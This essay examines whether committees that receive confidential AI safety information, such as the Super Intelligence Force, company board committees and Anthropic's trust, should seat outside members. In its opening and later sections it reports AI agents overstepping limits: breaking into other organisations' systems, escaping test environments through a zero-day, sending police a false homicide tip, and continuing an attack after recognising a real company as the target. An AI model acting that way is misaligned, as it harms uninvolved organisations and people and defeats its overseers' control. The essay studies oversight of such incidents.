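# Outside Members on Committees That Handle Confidential AI Safety Information

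## What the information is and who counts as an outsider

Governments, AI companies and industry bodies are setting up committees that receive confidential information about AI systems, such as incident reports, results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and details of how a company protects its models. An outside member works for neither the government that runs the committee nor a company it examines. Other fields that handle confidential information, including trade negotiation and medicine, have had to decide whether to admit outside members and on what terms.

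In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, told the Super Intelligence Force that its AI agents had used other organisations' systems without permission. The Force is a new federal unit for AI development and safety, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's required term for artificial intelligence within the federal government. An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer by itself in pursuit of a goal. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, one Claude model had sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, and in other cases they had exploited basic software flaws to run commands. Anthropic's own report did not name the outside organisations, and the company said some of them had asked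 not to be named.

Anthropic represents itself, not those organisations. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that four officials lead the Force: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office. The State Department at least shares an employer with them, the federal government, but a city police department does not, and neither would a private firm.

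An affected organisation may not know that it has anything to report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models taking security tests broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to reach the third. In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a public health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI found out in August and wrote to a public mailbox on September 10, and the news took five more days to reach the country's cyber department, as the prime minister complained in The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked an Australian public health service website* (2026).

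American guidance deals with this problem by asking companies to notify affected parties, not by making those parties committee members. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the first practice is for a company to tell everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the damage. The guidance is voluntary, though officials of the Force said in October that they now require companies to notify affected parties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction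 in definitions that NIST has put online. It defines incident reporting as one-way, from industry to an authority, and mentions affected parties only under incident response, which is the work of containment and repair.

An organisation that is notified learns the facts of its own case, but one with a seat on the committee could help judge that case and other people's cases.

### The information, sorted by reason for secrecy

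Confidential AI safety information is information about an AI system's risks, safeguards, incidents or security that its holder keeps from the public for safety, commercial, privacy or national-security reasons. Much of it arrives as incident reports. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys a hacker's hidden commands. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

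The reason AI safety information is confidential matters more than its subject when a committee decides who may read it. A committee that knows the reason can work out what harm a leak would do and when that harm would no longer be possible.

Some details would help an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face at first mentioned only an unspecified "package registry cache proxy". Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI named the product, JFrog's Artifactory, and JFrog confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Such details usually stay secret until the flaw is fixed and users have had time to install the fix. Stolen credentials can lose their value sooner. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026),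 Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which makes the old tokens useless. But some weaknesses have no quick fix. A blind spot in a monitoring system stays dangerous for as long as the company relies on that system, and a working method for making a pathogen deadlier may never be safe to publish.

Trade secrets stay sensitive for a different length of time. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss models that companies use internally. Their examples of sensitive business information are how a company divides its computing power and whether it has begun training a new model. They propose that companies tell auditors and regulators first which family an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. For computing figures that are hard to summarize, they suggest confidentiality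 agreements or private reports to regulators. A model's family stops being secret when the product launches, but United States law sets no fixed end date for trade secrets. It protects them for as long as they have value because others do not know them and their owner takes reasonable care to keep them secret. Because AI changes so quickly, most such secrets probably do not keep their value for long.

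Personal data is harder to illustrate because companies do not publish it. In the most serious of the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, the live records of a working business. Anthropic did not state whether the rows concerned identifiable people. If they did, a full transcript of the run could reveal their details to any committee that read it. Those details would need to stay confidential even after the software was fixed, because a patch does not make information such as a person's diagnosis any less private. European data-protection law covers living people and leaves data about the dead to national rules.

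A case from June 2026 involves classified material. An anonymous American official said in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a public hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a weakness within hours does not mean that the model could exploit it in that time. The public knows about these conflicting accounts, but the list of systems and flaws is restricted to people with a clearance (official permission to see restricted information after a background check). The American classification order of 2009 told officials to set a date or event for release, with ten years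 as the fallback and twenty-five as the ordinary limit, subject to exceptions. A file can therefore stay closed for years after engineers have fixed every flaw it describes.

Some information is only embarrassing. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI published this itself in a technical report. Knowing only that staff overlooked a warning would give an attacker little help. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that a company which admits how little its staff oversee its internal models may attract public or regulatory scrutiny, and they concede that summaries cannot fully remove this risk. Embarrassment is not one of the grounds in the definition above. It also has no natural end, because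 the reason for silence lasts as long as a job, a share price or a lawsuit depends on it.

Real documents mix information that is confidential for different reasons. In July Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. A transcript of its worst incident would presumably contain stolen credentials, perhaps customers' details, the design of a partner's test, and the passages in which the model recognised that its target was a real company and went on attacking. (Anthropic disclosed that last fact in its post.) Somebody has to decide which reason applies to each line, and the first person to do so will usually work for the company.

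A label then shows how widely readers may share the result. The October guidance is marked TLP:CLEAR, the least restrictive level of the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme common in cybersecurity. The most restrictive level, TLP:RED, limits a document to the individuals who receive it.

### Kinds of outsider

A personal-capacity member sits on a committee because of individual expertise and takes instructions from no one. An example is a university virologist who helps a committee interpret the results of a bioweapons test. No group sent her or can recall her, and she can change her position without anyone's approval.

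A representative member sits for an organisation or group, which expects the member to voice its interests. Some represent public-interest organisations, such as consumer associations or civil-liberties groups, which speak for a cause on behalf of many people who have never heard of them. Others represent an affected group, and their claim to speak rests on that group's exposure to the risk or harm under discussion. Affected groups include workers, patients, residents and users of an attacked service.

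The affected group is not always obvious. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that his company had worked closely with OpenAI and saw "no malicious intent" on its part, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own to hack another tech firm*. He was entitled to speak for his company, but the users who had to replace their access tokens were also affected, and they might take a less friendly view of both firms. Affected groups also differ in what they know. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and worked through a log of more than 17,000 events, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July learned of theirs from Anthropic.

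*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an auditor two tasks: to check rigorously whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and to measure its systems and practices against the standards that apply to them. The auditor comes from outside the company but gets extensive, secure access to information that the public cannot see. The auditor reads that information, reaches a conclusion and reports it. The auditor does not need a seat on a committee to do this, although a committee may well receive the report.

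The phrase "independent stakeholder" conflates independence and representation, which are different properties. A member's independence depends on who can pay, dismiss or instruct them, while representation concerns whose interests they voice and who may hold them to account for it. The virologist is independent and represents nobody. A trade-union official represents the union's members and may be wholly independent of the AI company, but she is not independent of the union, because she is there to speak for it. If a hospital association sends someone whose own hospital depends on the AI company's products at a steep discount, he may represent the hospitals faithfully, but he is not independent of the company.

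Measures that make outsiders more independent do little to make them more representative, and the reverse is also true. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit roles. Both measures protect independence, but neither would make an auditor represent anyone. An election among the users of an attacked service would produce a representative, but it would not settle who pays her. A balance rule, which legally requires a committee's membership to reflect the different interests or points of view at stake, also promotes representation, but a committee could satisfy it with members who all take money from the companies they examine.

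### Four grades of involvement

Outsiders also differ in how much access they get. In a hypothetical case, Carol Whitby runs the computer systems of a group of kidney clinics. An AI company's agent got into the clinics' booking site during a training run. The company has sent a committee a forty-page report on the incident, and the committee must advise whether the company may resume training.

At the lowest level of involvement, the committee consults her from outside. Its staff send her questions or invite her to a hearing, and she tells them how three days without bookings affected patients who need dialysis. She has not seen the report, so she cannot respond to anything in it, and nobody has to tell her how her evidence was used. The Super Intelligence Force has announced roughly this kind of involvement. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission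 Report On Technology's Risks*, it "will engage with" consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates, among others.

Now make her a member without access. She receives the agenda, hears the other members argue in open session and can press them on what they have left out. When they come to the report, the chair asks her to leave the room. Afterwards she may get a gist, a summary that conveys the substance of restricted material without its sensitive details: the agent left its test environment through a flaw in another firm's software and opened some booking records. From that she can ask how many records. She cannot check the answer. (The European Union's AI bodies likewise separate stakeholder seats from access to confidential files.)

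As a member with access, Whitby reads the report itself, once she has a clearance or has at least signed a promise of secrecy. She may not see all of it, because the need-to-know rule limits even a cleared person to what a particular task requires. She might get the pages on the booking site but not those on a bank that the same agent probed. The committee may also use staged access, which divides a document by sensitivity and lets fewer people see the more sensitive parts. On page 19 she reads the company's statement that the agent only read the clinics' records, but her own logs show that it altered some. She can tell the committee this, but at this grade the other members decide without her whether to act on it.

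Access also complicates reporting back, in which a representative member tells their group what the committee has learned or decided. This was simple while she knew nothing secret. Now she knows which flaw let the agent in, and she may have to keep that from the clinics that sent her.

With access and a vote, she has the same papers and the same duty of silence, but she can also change the outcome. If the other eight members split evenly on whether training may resume, her vote decides. That vote matters more on a committee that can stop a training run than on one that only advises, because a minister or a company may ignore advice. If she loses eight to one, the decision is still presented as the work of a committee that included the clinics, unless the rules let her publish a dissent.

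That last case may have been co-optation, in which a body absorbs its critics and gains legitimacy from their presence while their influence stays small. Co-optation can also happen at a hearing if nobody reads the evidence, so a higher grade does not rule it out.

The grades also do not always come in this order. Some committees could let every member vote on everything but show the restricted file to only a few. Whitby would then vote on the restart knowing only the gist of the file.

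## Who sits on American and company AI safety committees today

As far as is publicly known, nobody like Carol Whitby sits on the American committees that handle AI companies' confidential safety information. The outsiders who sit on or advise these committees include a former secretary of state, a venture capitalist and a retired central banker. They were chosen by the White House, a company's board or one another, and none is known to represent people harmed by an AI system.

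### The Super Intelligence Force

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026 and adopted its charter. That began a 120-day term, so its report to President Trump is due around February 12, 2027. Most of what the public knows about the charter comes from a copy that reporters obtained. Three people familiar with the discussions told POLITICO that the copy was authentic, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's story. The adopted text may differ from that copy.

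Companies already send the Force incident reports, as Anthropic did in October. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, will build a more regular system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says this system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Under the charter, the Force will also review the existing protocols for such reports. Hindustan Times reports that the Force may examine whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government, and UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* mentions automated alerts. Such alerts could reach the government before anyone at the company had decided how to describe the incident.

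For now the Force depends largely on companies' cooperation. Its leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late notification, but it has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has the legal power to demand documents and is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over agents that escaped their test environments. A company that reports an incident to the Force is therefore reporting to a body that one of its investigators helps to lead, which gives it reason both to cooperate and to choose its words carefully.

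The official members come from across the federal government. N1 lists the National Security Agency and the health department. Hindustan Times names Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An official from the health department might well understand what a broken booking system does to dialysis patients, but he works for the government, and Whitby's clinics could not instruct or replace him.

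The charter also lists two external participants: David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the administration's AI coordinator until March, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. According to N1, Sacks will provide "advice" on technology and Rice on national security. That word suggests that they do not vote, though the Force may not take formal votes at all, since it produces a report for the president and his chief of staff. Whether they will see companies' incident reports is unknown. Rice's career makes it plausible that she holds a clearance, but under the need-to-know rule someone at the Force would still have to approve her access to each file.

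Both may count as outside members. In Sacks's case the definition may be too easy to satisfy, because an investor can own part of a company without working for it. Nothing reported about the charter shows whether he must give up such holdings or stay out of discussions that affect them. (Their participation also raises a question under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside advice to federal agencies.)

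Other outsiders have only a promise of contact with the Force. When Trump announced the Force, he made it responsible for the government's contacts with AI companies, infrastructure operators, religious bodies, consumers and groups that campaign for the public interest, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The White House repeated the promise to consumer and civil-liberties groups after the October meeting. It is unknown which groups the Force will meet, or whether they will see any of its material before meeting.

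Civil-liberties groups have a particular reason to want more than a meeting. The Force's final report must cover threats to civil liberties, and the reporting system could itself be such a threat, because a company reporting a jailbreak may have to pass on what a customer typed. A group that does not know which customer data the system collects can only object to it in general terms.

Even a group that won a seat might not keep it long. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the Force's term or move its work to another agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. She was criticizing the government's AI policy as a whole, but her complaint applies to membership too, because the Force has no founding statute to guarantee anyone a seat.

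### The science council and the Justice Department

At the October meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists, engineers and business leaders with many more outsiders than the Force has. Gold lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and model control and accountability.

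The president appoints the council. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that it could have up to 24 members, that Sacks would be one of its two chairs, and that Trump had appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Sacks may therefore both advise the Force and help run the council that advises it. Meta and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety promises. Zuckerberg and Huang are not outside members for a report on whether companies control their models, because the subject includes their own conduct. Ellison's case is less obvious, but Oracle rents computing power to OpenAI and so has an interest in how fast OpenAI is allowed to train its models.

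It is not known whether the council will see the Force's incident reports. If it does not, it will have to judge model control without some of the best evidence. If it does, Zuckerberg could read about security failures at Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Meta. Under earlier presidents, the White House science office could request security clearances for council members who needed them for classified work, but clearances would not solve this problem. A background check is meant to establish whether a person can keep national secrets, while Anthropic would want to know whether a competitor could use its trade secrets. The council could keep executives from seeing files about their rivals, or give them a general summary.

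The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, has no outside members. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil AI cases and is the department's main contact with the Force. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists members from the FBI, the National Security Division, the Antitrust Division and other parts of the department, with two senior department officials as chairs. The task force asks prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It can therefore learn about cases long before the public does.

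There are good reasons to keep outsiders away from open criminal investigations, since suspects could destroy evidence and innocent people could lose their reputations. American law instead gives victims certain rights in their own cases. A 2004 statute gives victims of federal crimes, among other rights, a reasonable right to confer with the prosecutor. If prosecutors charged someone over the attack on the clinics' booking site, Whitby's clinics could use that right to explain the damage. They could not use it to influence which AI cases the department prioritizes, a question on which the task force makes recommendations.

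### Access to models before release

A June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their models before release. The White House has declined to publish the framework, so the public does not know which officials test the models, where the results go, whether any committee reviews them, or whether an outsider takes part.

The new framework might work like an older arrangement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. Government scientists test the models and discuss the results with the company, which doesn't require a committee. If the new framework works the same way, an outside group that wanted influence would have no seat to ask for and would first have to persuade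 the government to create a review panel.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the test results secret. An attacker could learn from a result which safeguard fails, but would learn much less from the rules on who receives it. The White House could also remove any passage that exposed a testing method. Outsiders who can't see the rules can't tell whether the government left affected groups out deliberately or never considered them.

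### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own AI standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the plan later said that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

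*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority would write rules on how companies test unreleased models and report safety incidents, and on how outside auditors earn certification. These tasks require different amounts of confidential information. The Authority could write a standard form for incident reports without reading any completed ones. But if it had to decide whether an auditor had missed something serious, it would probably need to read much of what the auditor had read. Its enforcement powers are undecided or at least unpublished, so it is unclear how much confidential material it would receive.

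It is also not publicly known who will sit on its board, who will choose the members, or whether any of them will come from outside the industry. The working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive.

One clue is that the companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA's bylaws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Public governors have full votes, so they can outvote the industry. However, they serve in a personal capacity. The firms elect some of the industry governors, but no investor association elects a public governor.

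If the Authority copied FINRA's board, outsiders would hold most of the votes, a bigger role than the Force has given any of them. The Authority might not resemble FINRA in other ways. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties. Most firms that trade securities for the public must also join FINRA, so they cannot avoid its rules by resigning. The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight for their own body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. With no agency above the Authority, its board might be the only place where someone from outside the companies could overrule them, so a weak board would be a bigger problem there than at FINRA.

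### Board committees under the White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on September 29. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Each signatory promised to create an independent committee "within or alongside" its board of directors, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). The committee would oversee the company's safety teams and its internal and external auditors, so it would need at least some of the auditors' confidential findings. Nobody has published what the committee will be entitled to see.

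The Accord is one page long and, as Stan notes, contains no penalties or timeline. A working group now handles it under Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It is unknown who will appoint the committees' members, or whether the committees will be able to stop a release or only comment on it.

Who sits on a company's AI safety committee depends largely on whether the committee is part of the board or separate from it. A committee within the board normally consists of directors, who are usually elected by shareholders and owe legal duties to the company. American stock exchanges call a director independent if he or she has no material relationship with the company beyond the board seat. An independent director has some freedom from the managers but may still need the support of whoever controls the shares. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg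 holds most of the shareholders' votes and can decide who sits on the board, so the company could meet the usual test of independence with directors he can remove.

A committee alongside the board can include people who are not directors. A company could ask a union, a hospital association or a group of users to choose a member, whose first duty could be to the people who chose them. The company would then have to decide what the member may read and whether the board must follow the committee's advice. Anthropic and OpenAI had oversight bodies before they signed, Anthropic's alongside its board and OpenAI's within its board. It is not yet clear whether they will present these bodies as the committees they promised.

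### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a trust alongside its board. The trustees can appoint a majority of the company's directors, and they advise its leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the trust in October 2026, when its members already included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, CNA reported. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined earlier.

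The trustees are outside members by the usual test. They hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The rule against financial stakes is a stronger protection than anything reported about the Force's external participants. The consultation gives Anthropic some influence over who oversees it, though less than a veto would. Neither the public nor any affected group has a say in choosing trustees, and the published biographies present them as distinguished individuals rather than as representatives of a group.

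The public knows only part of what the trustees see. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy required executives to share the reports behind certain decisions about dangerous capabilities with both the directors and the trustees. Those reports contained assessments that the company did not publish in full. It is unclear whether the trustees also get incident transcripts and security details, or summaries of them.

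Their power over a particular case is indirect. Suppose Anthropic wants to resume training after one of its agents has broken into a clinic. The trustees may advise against it, but no published rule gives them a vote. They elect directors, who supervise the executives who make the decision. Trustees who lost the argument could appoint different directors, but the training run might be over by then. This arrangement suits slow problems, such as a board that repeatedly puts revenue ahead of safety, better than urgent ones.

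When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but shareholders could also use it against trustees who were doing their job. The founders could probably not do this alone, because it takes an unusually large majority, but trustees considering a costly intervention must know it could happen.

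### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has a more direct influence on releases. The company created it in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

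The committee routinely receives restricted information. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. In October 2025, while changing its corporate structure, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee would stay under the non-profit foundation that controls the business. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board, not the business's, but he could attend the business's board meetings and receive its directors' papers. He has a vote on the committee but not at those meetings.

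Whether its members are outsiders depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Kolter's main job is at a university, but he is also a director of the foundation that controls the company under examination, and he owes that foundation legal duties. D'Angelo had a business connection, since Quora's app Poe offers OpenAI's models along with those of other firms. These ties don't prove that either member would let a dangerous model pass, but they show that a member can be independent of management without being independent of the company.

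The board chooses the members from among its own directors, so a group that wanted a seat would first have to get someone onto the board. None of the four members represented users, workers or the owners of systems that OpenAI's agents might attack.

The public also has little evidence of how they use their power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has delayed several releases or approved every one. Although he may have been protecting legitimate secrets, a yes or no without the model's name or the reason would help an attacker very little.

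### The bodies against the four grades

The table gives each body one of the four grades of involvement, as far as the evidence allows. "Unknown" means that no public account gives a clear answer.

| Body | Outsiders | Who appoints them | See restricted material? | Vote? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force: external participants | Sacks and Rice | Unknown; the charter lists them | Unknown | Probably not; they give "advice" | Unknown, below a vote |
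| Super Intelligence Force: consumer and civil-liberties groups | Groups not yet named | Nobody; they have no seats | Unknown | No | Consultation from outside, so far only promised |
| President's science council | Scientists and executives, some from companies under discussion | The president | Unknown | Unknown; the council advises | Unknown |
| Justice Department task force | None | Does not apply | No | No | None |
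| Voluntary framework for access before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; there may be no committee |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; planned for early 2027 |
| Accord's board committees | "Independent" members, not yet named | Unknown | Probably some audit findings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Personal-capacity trustees | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Some capability reports under the 2024 policy; otherwise unclear | On directors; advice only on risk decisions | Access in part, with a vote on directors only |
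| Safety and Security Committee | Directors who are not OpenAI executives | OpenAI's board | Yes | Yes, including on delaying a release | Access and a vote, if a director counts as an outsider |

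## The arguments for and against outside seats

Several of the American bodies above have no outside members or have not yet named any. Some arguments for and against adding them apply to every outside seat. Others apply only if a committee is large, shows its members restricted files or relies on voluntary reports, and a committee could address those by changing its design.

### A say for those who bear the risk

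The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Releasing an AI model or resuming a training run can seriously harm people who work for neither the company nor the government. Under the principle, that risk entitles them to influence the decision, but they have little influence now because the committee relies on files they cannot read. The committee should therefore give them a say, and a seat is one way to do that. Dahl wrote about governments, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend the principle to other organisations such as companies, so it could also cover a private body like the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

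It is hard to decide who counts as affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin addressed this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). As Lagerspetz explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), Goodin's reasoning starts with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only actual effects count, nobody knows whether A or B was entitled to take part until the decision has been made. Both had something at stake beforehand, so Goodin counts everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. That includes nearly everybody, because money or time spent on one project could have gone to any other. Goodin concluded that, ideally, nearly every person in the world would have a vote on nearly every decision, but he accepted that this was impractical and that real institutions could only approximate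 it. Lagerspetz replies that an ideal without boundaries doesn't help in drawing them. A committee with twelve seats would still have to decide whom to include.

Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, avoids this result by counting only effects on a person's ability to develop and govern their own life, such as effects on food, education or security. The more deeply a decision affects those interests, the stronger the person's claim to a say. So a dialysis patient who cannot book treatment has a strong claim, while someone who only found the clinics' website slow has almost none. Warren also points out that people can have influence in ways other than voting, including protest, legal standing and representation by advocacy groups.

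His version works better for past harm than for future harm. Carol Whitby's clinics are easy to identify as victims because an agent has already got into their booking site. But her committee must decide whether training may resume, and the next agent to escape may attack a port or a school. Her knowledge of what the last incident was like for its victims lets her represent future victims only roughly.

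One seat may also give affected people less control than the principle calls for. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million who have nothing at stake. Goodin had argued that the extra voters do no harm, because they would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz answers that people with no real stake often vote from prejudice or mistaken ideas about their interests. Whitby's eight colleagues would not vote at random either, because they might care about the company's schedule or about looking decisive.

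The principle therefore supports giving affected groups some influence over any such committee, but it does not show that they need a seat. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as an early warning: if a decision harms people who had no means of influencing it, someone should investigate why. A committee could pass that test by holding a good hearing. The principle also does not support a seat for the university virologist, who bears no special risk.

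### Harms that insiders miss

People who use an AI system or are harmed by it know things about its failures that its developers do not. Officials and company staff mostly see what the company recorded, so if nobody else takes part, they will miss some harms and misjudge others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety that Columbia University helped convene, argues for outside input because technical documents may leave out local knowledge and the experience of affected communities. Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), a report by a French think tank, gives the example of a Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system, which turned out to discriminate.

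The Dutch case also supports an argument against outside seats. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal without needing a seat on a committee inside the tax authority. If outsiders can share what they know at a hearing or through a newspaper, showing them confidential files seems an unnecessary risk.

But it took them years, during which the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents. And some knowledge is useful only to a person who has seen the file. Whitby could correct page 19 of the company's report only because she had read it. This argument therefore supports giving access to people who can check particular facts, but it doesn't give them a special claim to a vote.

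### Hidden mistakes

Secrecy can protect the people who impose it. Erwin Griswold argued the American government's case against newspapers that published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that officials who classify documents are mainly worried about embarrassment. In an earlier case, three widows sued after their civilian husbands died in the 1948 crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report even though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described mechanical faults and crew errors and revealed little about the equipment.

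The argument for an outside member is that someone without a stake should read the confidential file, because the people it would embarrass often decide whether it stays secret. They have a motive to exaggerate the danger of releasing it, and nobody who is denied the file can check their claim. OpenAI publicly disclosed that it had missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but a less candid company could have kept the same facts secret by calling them security details.

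A sceptic might answer that judges, inspectors general (who audit and investigate federal agencies from within) and professional auditors can already do this, and have more training. But the judges in the bomber case chose not to look, and inspectors general depend on the government they inspect, as President Trump showed when he dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025. An outside member whom neither the company nor the president could remove would be in a stronger position.

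However, this is a reason to appoint the virologist rather than Whitby, who has a stake because her clinics might sue the company. The argument also depends entirely on access to the full information, since a member who sees only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

### A witness the public can trust

The public cannot inspect confidential files, and it has reason to doubt officials and companies that judge their own work. A respected outsider who has read the same files could confirm that an official account is fair. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), a writer at Tech Policy Press objects that people are settling AI policy in meetings "closed to everyone but the people who called them". She wants the resulting institutions to be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even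 if they slowed AI development.

That poll shows that people want standards, but not that they want outsiders on committees. A more fundamental problem is that a distinguished outsider who sits on a committee and says nothing might win the committee trust it has not earned. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, a series of BBC talks, that institutions should worry less about winning trust and more about deserving it.

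An outside member bound by confidentiality could still serve as a witness for the public if the committee let her make a limited statement, such as that she had read the full report and found the public summary accurate. This would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. Without that permission, this argument for outside seats fails because the public could rely only on her reputation.

### Industry is already inside

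Governments that exclude outsiders to protect secrets often share those secrets with industry. American trade negotiators, for example, have long shown confidential drafts to cleared advisers who come mostly from business. A government that trusts a company executive with restricted information needs some reason besides her working outside government to reject a patients' representative. In AI, people with business experience also hold official posts. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force include Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, Uber's former chief business officer.

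Companies have a good claim to some of this information. JFrog, for example, had to learn about the flaw in its software because nobody else could fix it. But that reason covers only what a company needs to fix its own software, so it would not justify showing Mark Zuckerberg a file on OpenAI's security failures just because he sits on the president's science council.

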